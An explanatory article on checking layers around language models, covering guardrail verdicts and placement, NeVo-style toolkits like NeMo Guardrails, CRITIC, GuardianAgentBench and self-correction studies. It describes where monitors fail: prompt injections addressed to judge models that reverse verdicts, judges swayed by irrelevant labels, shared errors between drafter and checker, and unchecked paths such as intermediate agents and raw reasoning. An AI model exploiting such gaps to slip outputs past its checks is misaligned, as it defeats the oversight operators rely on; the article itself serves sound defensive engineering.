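# Using tools to check, block and reroute language model outputs

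## What a checking layer is and when it becomes circular

A checking layer is software that reads a language model's output and determines whether it can go on to users or other systems. Many companies add one because they now connect models to order databases, e-mail accounts and payment systems, where a mistake can cost money or delete a file. Developers usually call the individual checks *guardrails*. Some guardrails are a few lines of ordinary code. Others are language models, occasionally the same one that wrote the text, which makes it less obvious what the check adds.

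### One reply from draft to release

A model cannot look up an order or send a message on its own, so a surrounding program, the *controller*, does it. LangChain, a company that makes an open-source library for building such programs, calls this program the executor and describes it as repeatedly calling the model, running the tools the model has chosen and passing the results back. A *tool* is any function the controller can call, such as a search engine, a code runner, a logic solver or another language model. When the result of one call determines the next call or supplies its input, the calls form an *action chain*. A *checker* is one or more tools that evaluate an output or a proposed tool call before it takes effect, and its decision is the *verdict*.

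In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that her headphones have stopped working and asks for a refund. The shop refunds purchases up to 30 days old; after that it offers a repair or store credit. The controller passes her message to the model, which first outputs a request to look up her order. The controller runs the lookup and returns the result, a $120 order delivered 38 days ago. The model then drafts a reply that apologises and promises a full refund.

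Before the draft goes to the customer, the controller sends it to a second language model, which is instructed only to report whether the draft offers a refund, and of how much. The second model returns two fields, "refund: yes" and "amount: 120". A short piece of ordinary code compares them with the order record, finds that 38 is more than 30, and returns a failure. The controller sends the draft back to the first model with the reason attached. The new draft offers store credit. Both checking steps run again, the code finds nothing wrong, and the controller releases the reply.

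### Six verdicts and four places for a check

The controller in this story used two verdicts, *retry with feedback* and *pass*. It could also have used *block*, in which case the customer would have received a stock message or an error.

To *rewrite* is to change the text without calling the model again. Guardrails AI, which makes checking software, shows a filter that replaces a name and an e-mail address with placeholders. This works for personal data, but deleting words can leave text that makes no sense. In another Guardrails AI example, a filter removes the swear word from "damn you!" and returns "you!". Cutting "full refund" from the headphone reply would work little better.

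To *reroute* is to send the task to a different model or procedure, such as a fixed refund form. The remaining verdict is to *hand to a person*. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works. The run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and the application can store the state. After someone approves or rejects the action, the same run resumes where it stopped.

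Products divide this list differently. With Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, a developer's check can allow, block, redact or retry, and it can also defer tool calls for approval. Guardrails AI also has a setting that logs a failed check but sends the text out unchanged, so the customer sees the same text as if it had passed.

A check can go on the user input, the tool call, the tool result or the final output, the four places named in Microsoft's guardrail documentation. At the user input, the shop could turn away an off-topic message before paying for a call to the main model. It should stop a refund payment at the tool call, because the money has not moved yet. The tool result needs its own check when outsiders can write to the database or web page that the tool reads. At the final output, the shop would check what the reply promises the customer.

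All four have timing problems. In OpenAI's *Guardrails*, input checks run alongside the main model by default, which saves time, but the model may already have run a tool when a check is triggered. Output often reaches the user while the model is still writing it, so the filter for personal data in LangChain's *Guardrails* holds back the last 128 characters to catch an address that arrives in two pieces. If a match is longer than 128 characters, its beginning can still reach the user. By default, the filter checks only the user's messages, and a developer has to switch it on for outputs and tool results.

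Some paths also have no checks. An *agent* is a model that chooses its own tool calls, and several agents may work in sequence. In OpenAI's kit, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the last, and tool checks don't cover the built-in tools that run shell commands or operate a computer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that checks at each agent's boundary do not inspect the data that moves between agents through tools. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* partly addresses these gaps by running checks before and after every model call, including those in intermediate steps. OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

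### How tools came to include models

The idea that a tool can itself be a language model goes back to 2022. In May, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design from AI21 Labs in which a router passes each request to one of several modules. A module could be a calculator, a database or another language model, and its output could go to the user or to another module. In October, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) let the model choose each step. The model wrote a thought, then an action such as a Wikipedia search, read the result, and wrote the next thought. LangChain appeared the same month. According to LangChain's *Philosophy*, the "chains" in its name were predetermined sequences of steps, and the library added agents on the ReAct pattern in December. *Key Concepts*, a page of LangChain's early documentation, lists as possible tools utilities such as search,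 "other chains, or even other agents". Developers could then use existing methods to build a checker that calls a model that calls another checker.

### Four jobs for a language model inside a check

The refund check used a language model, but ordinary code produced the verdict. How much a verdict depends on a model varies with the model's job, which may be writing the rules or tests, translating text for another program, extracting evidence, or judging.

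Rules and tests can come from a model before there is any output to check. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) studied fourteen *decision models*, which return a probability for a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question without writing any text. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a checklist of three to six questions for each task, on top of six standard ones. In a separate setup, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer, and the decision model only had to report whether a response's final answer agreed with it. The checklists helped mainly the weaker decision models. The reference answers did more. With them, the decision model Jev rose from 82.3 to 91.4 percent correct on JudgeBench, a test made of 350 pairs of answers, but fell from 81.7 to 75.4 percent on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four responses. If the reference answer is wrong, this kind of check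 also passes any response that gives the same wrong answer.

*Formalization* means translating a rule or statement from ordinary language into logic that a program can evaluate. The second model in the refund story did this when it turned a polite paragraph into two fields. A mistake in this step can make the result wrong even if the program is flawless. Karpas and colleagues trained a model to read an arithmetic question, extract the numbers and the operation, and pass them to a calculator. After training on single-digit additions, the system got nine-digit additions right every time. After training on numbers written in digits, it got only 15.6 percent right when the test questions spelled the numbers out as words. All of those errors came from what the model passed to the calculator.

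The same weakness limits a *sound checker*, which never passes an output that breaks the rule it enforces. The date comparison in the refund check is sound for the fields it receives. But if the translating model misses a refund promise worded as "we'll make this right on your card", it fills in "refund: no" and the check passes the draft with the promise in it.

A model that extracts evidence chooses what to search for, reads the results and picks out the relevant lines. Yao and colleagues had Google's PaLM-540B do this through a simple Wikipedia interface. They labelled 50 of its wrong answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more passages to answer. They attributed none of them to invented facts, compared with 56 percent when the same model reasoned from memory. In 23 percent, however, the search had returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover, so relying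 on outside evidence made the answer depend on the model's choice of search terms.

A model has the most authority when it serves as a *model judge*, which decides whether an output or an action is acceptable. LangChain's sample code puts the response into a prompt for a one-word answer, SAFE or UNSAFE, and replaces the response if the judge returns UNSAFE. Any other answer counts as a pass, even an empty one. Ordinary code therefore still turns the judge's answer into a verdict, and that code can have faults. OpenAI publishes an example in which a judge decides whether a customer wants help with maths homework. The code in its guide to human review stops the run when the answer is yes, but the code in its JavaScript guide stops the run when the answer is no, evidently by mistake.

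### Shared errors, swayed judges and endless regress

A check is *circular* when its verdict depends on the model that wrote the output, on text that model controls, or on another model with the same weaknesses. Circularity creates three risks.

A check is most plainly circular when the checker shares the drafting model's errors. If the drafting model treats "we'll make this right on your card" as a courtesy that commits the shop to nothing, a second copy of that model will probably interpret it the same way. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's program for running checks around a chat model, can send a draft back for checking to the model that wrote it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) cites earlier findings that model judges prefer their own outputs to those of people or other models, which those studies link to the judge's ability to recognise its own style. Using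 a judge from another company only partly solves the problem, because different models also make the same mistakes more often than would be expected by chance.

A checker lets through more bad outputs when it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad. The *false negative rate* is the share of bad outputs that the checker lets through, and the *false positive rate* is the share of good outputs that it blocks. If the false negative rate is 20 percent and the false positive rate is 5 percent, the checker lets through 20 of the 100 bad outputs and blocks 45 of the 900 good ones. Now suppose that half of the bad outputs come from mistakes that the checker also makes. It misses all 50 of those and 20 percent of the other 50, so 60 bad outputs get through and the false negative rate rises to 60 percent.

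| | Bad outputs released | Good outputs blocked | Total blocked | Bad share of what goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Checker that misses 20% | 20 | 45 | 125 | 2.3% |
| Checker that misses 60% | 60 | 45 | 85 | 6.6% |

The worse checker is still better than none, but its log can make it look good. It blocks 85 outputs where the other blocks 125, and an operator who sees only the log could take the lower number as a sign that the drafting model has improved. Testing may not expose the problem either. A developer who tests the checker on bad outputs from people or unrelated models may well measure a miss rate of 20 percent, then use it on outputs where the true rate is 60 percent.

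Another risk is that the text a judge reads may contain instructions meant for the judge. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. The customer with the headphones could write that a supervisor has already approved her refund and that any reviewer should accept it. If the drafting model repeats this in its reply, the judge will read it too.

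Subramanian measured the effect by taking pairs in which the judge had originally chosen correctly and adding a note to the evaluator at the end of the wrong answer. The note reversed between 0.4 and 2.3 percent of the correct verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 (tested with and without extended reasoning). It reversed 77.3 percent for Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Among the fourteen decision models, the share reversed ranged from 0 to 49 percent. Accuracy was a poor guide to vulnerability, since the most vulnerable of these models, Mercury-Decide, ranked third for accuracy. Subramanian used home-made notes rather than an established set of attacks, so someone who tried many wordings against one particular judge would probably reverse more verdicts than these figures suggest.

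Text can sway a model that judges answers even when it contains no instructions. Marioriyad and colleagues had two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare pairs of answers with labels that had nothing to do with quality. On 100 pairs of explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950. With the labels swapped, it chose the same answers 42 percent of the time. Both models also had to give reasons, which never mentioned the labels and instead praised clarity or completeness, so a developer who audited the judge by reading its explanations would have missed the labels' influence. These are older models, and the labels affected Gemini's choices less.

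The remaining risk is endless regress, because a check that calls a model produces more model output that may itself need checking. In OpenAI's homework example, the judging model is run the same way as the model it guards but has no guardrail of its own. A developer could add one, but that would introduce another unguarded model call. Every real system ends the chain somewhere, with ordinary code, a person, or a model whose answer is accepted unchecked. Subramanian tested a system in which a decision model judged every item and sent those it was unsure of to Claude Opus 5.5. On LLMBar, a test of 419 pairs, this system matched the 91.7 percent accuracy of Opus judging everything, while sending Opus only 17 percent of the items. Still, nobody reviews Opus's answers, and items that the decision model judges confidently but wrongly are never sent to Opus.

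Regress can also occur as a loop over time, in which a checker rejects a draft, the model produces much the same draft again, and the checker rejects that too. Yao and colleagues saw a similar problem in ReAct, where the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions and could not get out of the loop. They found that more steps did not help, so they capped the number at seven for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, a set of claims to verify. A cap ends the loop, but the controller still needs a rule for what to do next. In one version of their system, it rerouted the question to the same model without the search tool, sampled 21 answers and took the most common one. Scores rose, from 27.4 to 35.1 percent on HotpotQA, but the questions that search had failed to answer now got answers without outside evidence. For security work, where a wrong action may be irreversible, OpenAI instead recommends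 blocking the action by default if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

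## NeMo Guardrails: a program that runs checks around a chat model

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source Python toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, describe it as a proxy between the user and a language model. Messages pass through it in both directions, and the developer's rules, called *rails*, determine what happens to them.

### Events, flows and actions

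The toolkit's controller is a loop that responds to *events*, such as a new message from the user or the start or end of a function call. An event can start a *flow*, a short script in Colang, a language that mixes English with Python. Flows run *actions*, which are functions that developers write in Python. An action can call a database, a search engine or a language model.

A flow for the online shop with the 30-day refund rule might look like this:

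```
define flow refund request
  user ask for refund
  $days = execute get_order_age
  if $days > 30
    bot offer store credit
  else
    bot offer refund
```

The line "user ask for refund" is meant to match refund requests however customers word them. The program first turns each message into a short label, called a canonical form. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, an action finds the five closest messages among the developer's examples, puts them into a prompt and uses the language model to generate the label. If no flow matches the label, the model also chooses the next step.

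A language model therefore helps decide which rules apply, and it can get this wrong. Rebedea and colleagues tested the labelling on 231 banking questions from 77 categories. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave the right label 77 percent of the time when it could draw on all the example messages, but only 50 percent with one example per category. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 38 percent of the time, partly because it worded its labels more freely, and 73 percent when the program also accepted labels with a similar meaning. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better. Still, if the model mislabels a refund request, the program may never compare the dates.

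### One message from arrival to reply

Rails can act at five stages: input, retrieval, dialog, execution and output. Suppose the customer with the broken headphones includes her email address in her refund request.

The input rails run before the main model. One replaces the e-mail address in the message with a placeholder. Another uses a language model to check whether the message would make the bot break its rules. If it would, the flow sends "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" and stops, so the main model never drafts a reply.

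The dialog rails run next. The model labels the message, which starts the refund flow, and the flow calls the action that looks up the age of the order. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, execution rails govern which actions can run and how the program validates their inputs and outputs. The action returns 38 as part of a new event, and the flow takes the branch for store credit. The toolkit redirects a conversation at this stage, and ordinary code makes the choice once the label is right.

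If the developer has written a fixed message for "offer store credit", the program then sends it to the customer. Otherwise the main model writes one. If the shop has a knowledge base, the program looks up relevant passages to include in the model's prompt, and retrieval rails can remove or change them first.

The output rails read the finished draft and can allow, edit or block it, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*. If the draft fails the standard output check, the user gets the same fixed refusal as before. A developer can choose a more helpful response. When an answer about an employment report fails a fact check, one of NVIDIA's example flows withdraws it and tells the user that the bot does not know. Neither flow sends the draft back to the model for another attempt.

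The standard output check would probably miss a draft that wrongly promises her a refund. The simpler sample prompt in NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* has the judge model check only whether the text is illegal, unethical or harmful, and a friendly promise of $120 looks like none of these. A developer could add the refund rule to the prompt, but the sample prompts include only the reply and sometimes the customer's message, so the judge would not have the order's age of 38 days. The shop would need its own action to compare the draft with the order record, or a fixed message to use in place of the model's reply.

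### The self-check rails

Four of the toolkit's built-in rails send a question to a language model and turn its answer into a verdict. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* describes the last two in the table in more detail.

| Self-check | What the model reads | What it has to answer | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message | Would this make a model break its rules? | Fixed refusal |
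| Output | The draft, sometimes with the user's message | Is the draft illegal, unethical or harmful? | Fixed refusal |
| Facts | The draft and the retrieved passages | Do the passages support the draft? | Fixed refusal |
| Hallucination | The draft and two more answers to the same question | Do the answers agree? | "Don't know" message, or the draft with a warning |

The fact check runs only where the developer has switched it on, such as for every question about a certain report. It compares the draft only with the passages, so it will approve a false reply if the passages contain the same error.

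The hallucination check is for questions without supporting documents. It takes its method from SelfCheckGPT, an earlier technique that works because a model tends to invent different details each time it answers. The program sends the model the same question two more times, then prompts a model to judge whether the original reply agrees with the new ones. This can expose a made-up date, but a common misconception would probably appear in all three answers and pass the check.

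By default, the main model answers these questions, so it judges its own replies, but a developer can assign a different model. For an output check, the program uses the model assigned to that particular check. If there is none, it uses the one assigned to output self-checks in general, and otherwise the main model. NVIDIA's example uses GPT-5.5 for the chat and GPT-4.1 mini for two output checks, one for inappropriate content and one for leaked data. Although these are different models, both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

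The default can also change which model performs the self-checks without anyone intending it. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails Terminology* describes a plug-in version of the toolkit in which each request includes the name of the main model, and that model performs the self-checks. An application that switches some customers to a cheaper chat model would therefore also use the cheaper model to check their conversations.

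The result of a check also depends on the code that reads the judge's answer. In the version that Rebedea and colleagues printed, the output check blocked a draft if the judge's answer contained the letters "no" and passed it otherwise. It therefore passed a draft when the judge's answer was empty, and would have blocked a harmless one if the judge wrote "yes, this is not harmful". The current input and output checks treat an empty answer as unsafe by default. Reasoning models can return an empty answer because they use up their whole allowance of text before reaching a yes or no. The default allowance is 1,024 *tokens*, the word fragments in which models read and write, and NVIDIA advises developers to set a larger one where the model needs it. If they don't, the current checks will block good replies.

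### Why the checks do not check each other

The way the toolkit runs actions keeps it from checking its own checks endlessly. According to NVIDIA's *Action Parameters Reference*, the program can give an action direct access to the language model. The action sends its prompt straight to the model and gets the answer back as an ordinary function result. The controller records that result as the end of an action, not as a bot message. Output rails respond to bot messages, so the judge's "yes" or "no" does not trigger them. The loop stops when no flow has a next step left.

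The refusal is different because it is a bot message. The fact-checking flow switches off its own trigger before it runs the check, so any refusal that follows does not start a second check. The refusal is fixed text, and the flow stops after sending it.

These safeguards prevent recursion by leaving the judge's answer unchecked. Other model calls inside an action also go unchecked unless the developer adds a rail for them. For example, if an action has a model summarise a web page, a prompt injection in the page could affect the summary. The developer could instead have the action send its prompt to the toolkit's own server, which would run the rails on it, but the recursion would return if those rails called the same action again.

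### The 2023 evaluation

Rebedea and colleagues tested the input and output checks on 200 prompts. Half were harmful requests from an Anthropic dataset, all with the highest rating for getting models to reply inappropriately. The other half were genuine requests for help.

Without the checks, text-davinci-003 refused 24 of the 100 harmful prompts. The input check raised that number to 87, and using both checks raised it to 97 but also blocked 5 of the 100 helpful prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 93 percent of the harmful prompts without the checks. Using both checks raised that to close to 99 percent and blocked 2 percent of the helpful prompts.

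The improvement for text-davinci-003 is striking because the same model apparently did the checking. It complied with 76 harmful requests but flagged most of them when asked whether a model should answer them. Self-checking can therefore work when a model can detect a problem but does not act on it while answering. It should help less when the model cannot detect that a reply is wrong. The prompts came from an existing collection, so nobody had written them to fool this particular checker.

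To test the fact check, the researchers used MS MARCO, a collection of questions with passages and answers. They had text-davinci-003 rewrite correct answers into similar-looking ones that the passage no longer supported, then mixed equal numbers of good and bad answers. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo each judged about 80 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at spotting the bad answers, and text-davinci-003 was better at accepting the good ones. Text-davinci-003 may have been more likely to accept the bad answers because it had written them, but the experiment did not test this.

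The hallucination test was smaller, with 20 questions that each had a false premise, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. Text-davinci-003 never pointed out the false premise, but the check caught 70 percent of the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected the premise or expressed doubt in 65 percent of cases on its own, and adding the check raised this to 95 percent. All 20 questions were unanswerable, so the test could not measure how often the check would reject a correct answer.

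The rails also roughly tripled the cost and the waiting time, because labelling the message, choosing the next step and writing the reply took three model calls, one after another. The current version can combine these steps in a single call, though NVIDIA warns that this may reduce quality.

### Guard models and a second engine

NVIDIA now suggests using a model built for safety checks when a general model doesn't follow the self-check prompt reliably. The options include its own Nemotron Content Safety, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. NVIDIA also supplies models that detect off-topic messages and *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. With a separate safety model, the check no longer depends on the model that wrote the reply, but the text being checked may still influence the result.

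The toolkit also has a second engine, IORails, for applications that mainly need fast input and output checks. It skips Colang and calls the check actions directly. Users had to switch on an early version by hand, and, according to NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*, it ran only checks for content safety, off-topic messages and jailbreaks. NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support* now says IORails can run 33 of 34 built-in input checks and 29 of 36 output checks. The recommended Python interface chooses IORails automatically when the configuration allows. The self-checks for facts and hallucinations still need the older engine because they use retrieved passages or the earlier prompt, which IORails does not keep. The refund flow also needs the older engine because IORails has no dialog rails.

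If a check crashes, IORails generally blocks the message. It runs rails that rewrite text before rails that judge it, so the judging rails receive text from which, for example, e-mail addresses have already been removed. It can also start the main model while the input checks are still running and discard the reply if one of them blocks the message. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, IORails does not do this when an input rail rewrites the message, because the model would receive the original.

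In both engines, the output rails check a model's final answer but not the reasoning it writes first. An application can request the two separately. If it requests a plain message from IORails instead, the reasoning comes before the answer in that message, and displaying the message unchanged will show the customer text that no output rail has checked.

IORails can also check individual tool calls and their results. The developer can use a text pattern, a fixed logical expression or a model judge. For example, an expression could stop any refund above $200 without calling a model. The older engine cannot run these checks, so if a configuration combines them with a feature that only the older engine supports, such as the refund flow, the program stops with an error instead of dropping the checks without warning.

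### Checks around tool calls: GuardianAgentBench

Evidence on how much tool-call checks help comes from a separate project, *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 tasks in areas such as e-mail, calendars and customer service, with simulated tools. In 182 of them, the researchers made a tool's response harder to handle, for example by leaving out data or hiding an instruction in it. An agent passed a task only if it made the right tool calls in the right order and reported the results accurately.

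The researchers tested six models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. They ran each model in three frameworks for building agents: LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara. Seven of the eight researchers work for the company that makes Vectara. The framework made little difference. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara, scored 74.8 percent.

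Naik and colleagues then added three checks to LlamaIndex. Before a tool runs, one check looks for missing or unsuitable arguments, another for a required tool that the agent has skipped, and the third for redundant or irrelevant calls. The program then allows the call, blocks it, or gives the agent a list of the problems and has it try again. If the problems remain after two retries, the program blocks the call and alerts a person.

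The researchers call these checks "rule-based", but all three use Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge. Ordinary code could have compared the arguments with the tool's required format, but it is harder to write a fixed rule for whether the agent has skipped a necessary step.

The checks raised the scores of all six models, and the gains ranged from 2.8 points for GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Adding safety instructions to the agent's own prompt worked less well. It raised DeepSeek's score by 5.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4, and it lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's by 0.3.

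For Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers also compared the results task by task. Without the checks, the agent passed 429 tasks and failed 151. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 and failed 2 of the 429. Naik and colleagues report the 2 failures as a false positive rate of 0.5 percent, but they calculate that rate from tasks rather than individual verdicts. If a check wrongly rejected a call and the agent recovered on the next try, the task still counted as a pass. An agent's results can also vary between runs, and the researchers do not report a repeat run without the checks, so a few of the 30 recoveries might have happened anyway.

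Claude Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks and graded the results. If its interpretation of a task was wrong, the checks could push an agent towards the same error, which the model would then grade as correct. This risk is lower because at least two people had to approve each task and the model's grades matched human judgments in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

Even with the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed 121 of the 151 tasks. This may be partly because the checks run only when an agent proposes a tool call, so they cannot catch an agent that skips the last required call and goes straight to its answer. Without the checks, missing calls made up 46 percent of this agent's failures. A check on tool calls also cannot correct a final answer that misreports what the tools returned.

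## CRITIC: a model revises its answers with search and code tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at Tsinghua University and Microsoft, has a model check its own draft with a search engine, a program runner or a toxicity scorer, and then revise it. NeMo Guardrails, by contrast, normally sends the user a fixed refusal when a reply fails a check. The CRITIC researchers repeated their experiments without the tools, so their results show how much the outside evidence adds.

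### Draft, search, critique, revise

The model first drafts an answer. The controller puts the draft into a prompt with the question "What's the problem with the above answer?" and a few worked examples of critiques. When the model writes a search query, the controller runs it and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there. After finishing its critique, the model writes a revised answer, which can go through the same steps again. The method needs no training, so it also works with models that developers can only use through an API.

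For factual questions, the controller searched Google, opened the top page and returned at most 400 characters from it. It allowed up to seven searches and three rounds of revision, and stopped early if the answer stayed the same twice in a row. In the general version of the method, the loop also stops when the critique contains no objections. Both stopping conditions depend on the model's own text, and no ordinary code compares the answer with the evidence.

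In one published example, the model was asked who the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire is, and its draft named Darryl Keen. In its critique, the model first noted that the draft gave a name, as the question required. It then searched for the question itself, which returned nothing useful. It next searched for the sentence in its draft and found a page that described Keen as retired and listed his term as ending in July 2021. The model at first called this consistent with its draft, but then searched for a successor and found that Alex Woodman had taken over in September 2021. Its revised answer named Woodman, with Keen as his predecessor.

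Google supplied the facts here, and the model chose the three queries, picked out the relevant lines, wrote the critique and changed the answer. If it had stopped after calling the second result consistent, Keen would have stayed in the answer despite the evidence that he had retired. The dataset's answer key still listed Keen, so the automatic scoring marked the corrected answer wrong.

### What the tools added

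Gou and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model) and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. For question answering, they used 500 questions from each of three datasets. For mathematics, the model wrote a Python program to solve a word problem, and the controller returned the program's result or error message. For toxicity, the model continued 1,000 harmless openings that tend to draw out offensive text. The feedback came from Perspective, a free Google service that scores text for insults, profanity and the like.

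In the versions without tools, the model wrote its own "evidence", reviewed its program without seeing the result, or scored its own text for toxicity. These are the results for ChatGPT:

| Test | First answer | Revised without tools | Revised with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
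| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Openings with a toxic continuation (lower is better) | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

On factual questions, ChatGPT gained 6.7 points on average with search and 1.5 without it. Text-davinci-003 gained 5.4 points with search and lost 0.4 without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from outside evidence. On TriviaQA, though, sampling ten answers from ChatGPT without search and taking the most common one scored 75.4 percent, slightly more than CRITIC.

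A separate test, in which ChatGPT judged whether its own answers were correct, helps explain why the model needed search. On HotpotQA, its judgments were right 54.0 percent of the time without search and 76.5 percent with it. On TriviaQA, they were right 83.8 percent of the time without search, which is worse than calling every answer correct (86.4 percent). With search, they were right 88.2 percent of the time.

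In the mathematics tests, by contrast, most of the benefit came from having the model look at its program again, although Gou and colleagues stress the importance of external feedback. ChatGPT gained 7.0 points on average with the program runner and 5.5 without it, so the tool accounted for only about a fifth of the gain. For text-davinci-003, the gains were about 7 and 5 points.

The CRITIC paper's error analysis suggests why. ChatGPT's first program was wrong on 363 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, but only 21 of those programs had a syntax error or crashed. The other 342 ran normally and printed a wrong number, so the model had to detect the error itself. It fixed 57 percent of the programs that printed something unreasonable, such as a negative amount, but only 27 percent of those with an ordinary reasoning error. In total it fixed 117 wrong programs and broke 41 correct ones. A code runner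 can find more errors when it has tests to run, though a model that writes its own tests may repeat its misunderstanding in them.

In one published example, a program about students in a dance class printed 55 when the right answer was 60. When the model critiqued the program, it accepted 55 because the number lay between 0 and 100, then went through the code line by line and judged it correct. The model still wrote a different program, which printed 60. If the controller had stopped at the favourable critique, it would have kept the wrong answer.

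On toxicity, the whole gain came from the tool, Perspective, which also measured the result. The controller had the model keep revising until Perspective's score fell below 10 percent. The researchers then measured the share of openings for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 50 percent. That share fell from 19.2 to 4.0 percent, which shows that the loop can lower Perspective's scores, but human readers might have rated some of the texts differently.

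### Self-correction without tools in 2023

Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois tested self-correction without outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds. Their tests included GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

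CRITIC also reports a rerun of the procedure with a stopping rule from some earlier studies, which ends the loop as soon as the model's answer matches the correct one.

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds on its own | Answer key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
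| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, accuracy cannot fall, because the loop revises only wrong answers. Even random changes to those answers would sometimes raise the score. A real application has no answer key. Without it, both models changed correct answers to wrong ones so often that their accuracy fell. GPT-3.5 did this most on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant and the request to find problems may push the model towards one of them.

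Gou and colleagues also tested a version of CRITIC that revised only the wrong answers. It raised ChatGPT's score on AmbigNQ to 69.6 percent, compared with 62.0 percent for normal CRITIC. The gap comes largely from correct answers that the normal version made wrong, so even with search the model often could not tell when its answer was already correct.

Huang and colleagues found two other ways in which earlier studies had made self-correction look better than it was. One was to ignore the extra model calls. On GSM8K, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0 percent with nine responses in total, while a majority vote among nine responses scored 88.2 percent. The other was to leave part of the task out of the first prompt. In one experiment, the model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang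 and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the first attempts covered 81.8 percent of the words, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 percent. Something similar may explain CRITIC's large gain on TabMWP without tools, since the critique prompt came with worked examples of its own.

When GPT-3.5 revised its GSM8K answers without tools, its score rose 4.5 points in Gou and colleagues' study but fell 1.2 points in Huang and colleagues' study. This may be because Gou and colleagues had it write programs and showed it examples of critiques, while Huang and colleagues had it reason in words. Follow-up studies reported that GPT-4 was also unreliable at checking its own plans.

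### Newer models and the 2023 conclusions

All of these models are now obsolete, and newer ones often do improve their answers without tools. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, and the models' average accuracy rose on every benchmark. The largest gains came on puzzles where the model must set each variable to true or false to make a logical formula true. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 percent and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100 percent, and no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1 percent of the puzzles.

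The old problem remains where answers are harder to check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75 percent of the questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 13.25 percent. It had initially answered only 35 percent correctly, so it lost more than a third of its correct answers.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on up to three tests each. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Zhang uses a formula that shows when this happens. If *A* is the share of first answers that are correct, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *H* the share of correct answers that it spoils, then

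change in accuracy = (1 − *A*) × *R* − *A* × *H*

Two of Zhang's cases show how much starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, both fixed 35 percent of their wrong answers. The 8B model started with only 17 percent correct, so it gained 25.5 points even though it spoiled 19 percent of its correct answers. The 70B model spoiled just 5 percent but lost 1.1 points because it started at 89 percent. By the same formula, a model that starts at 95 percent and fixes 35 percent of its errors loses accuracy if it spoils more than 1.8 percent of its correct answers.

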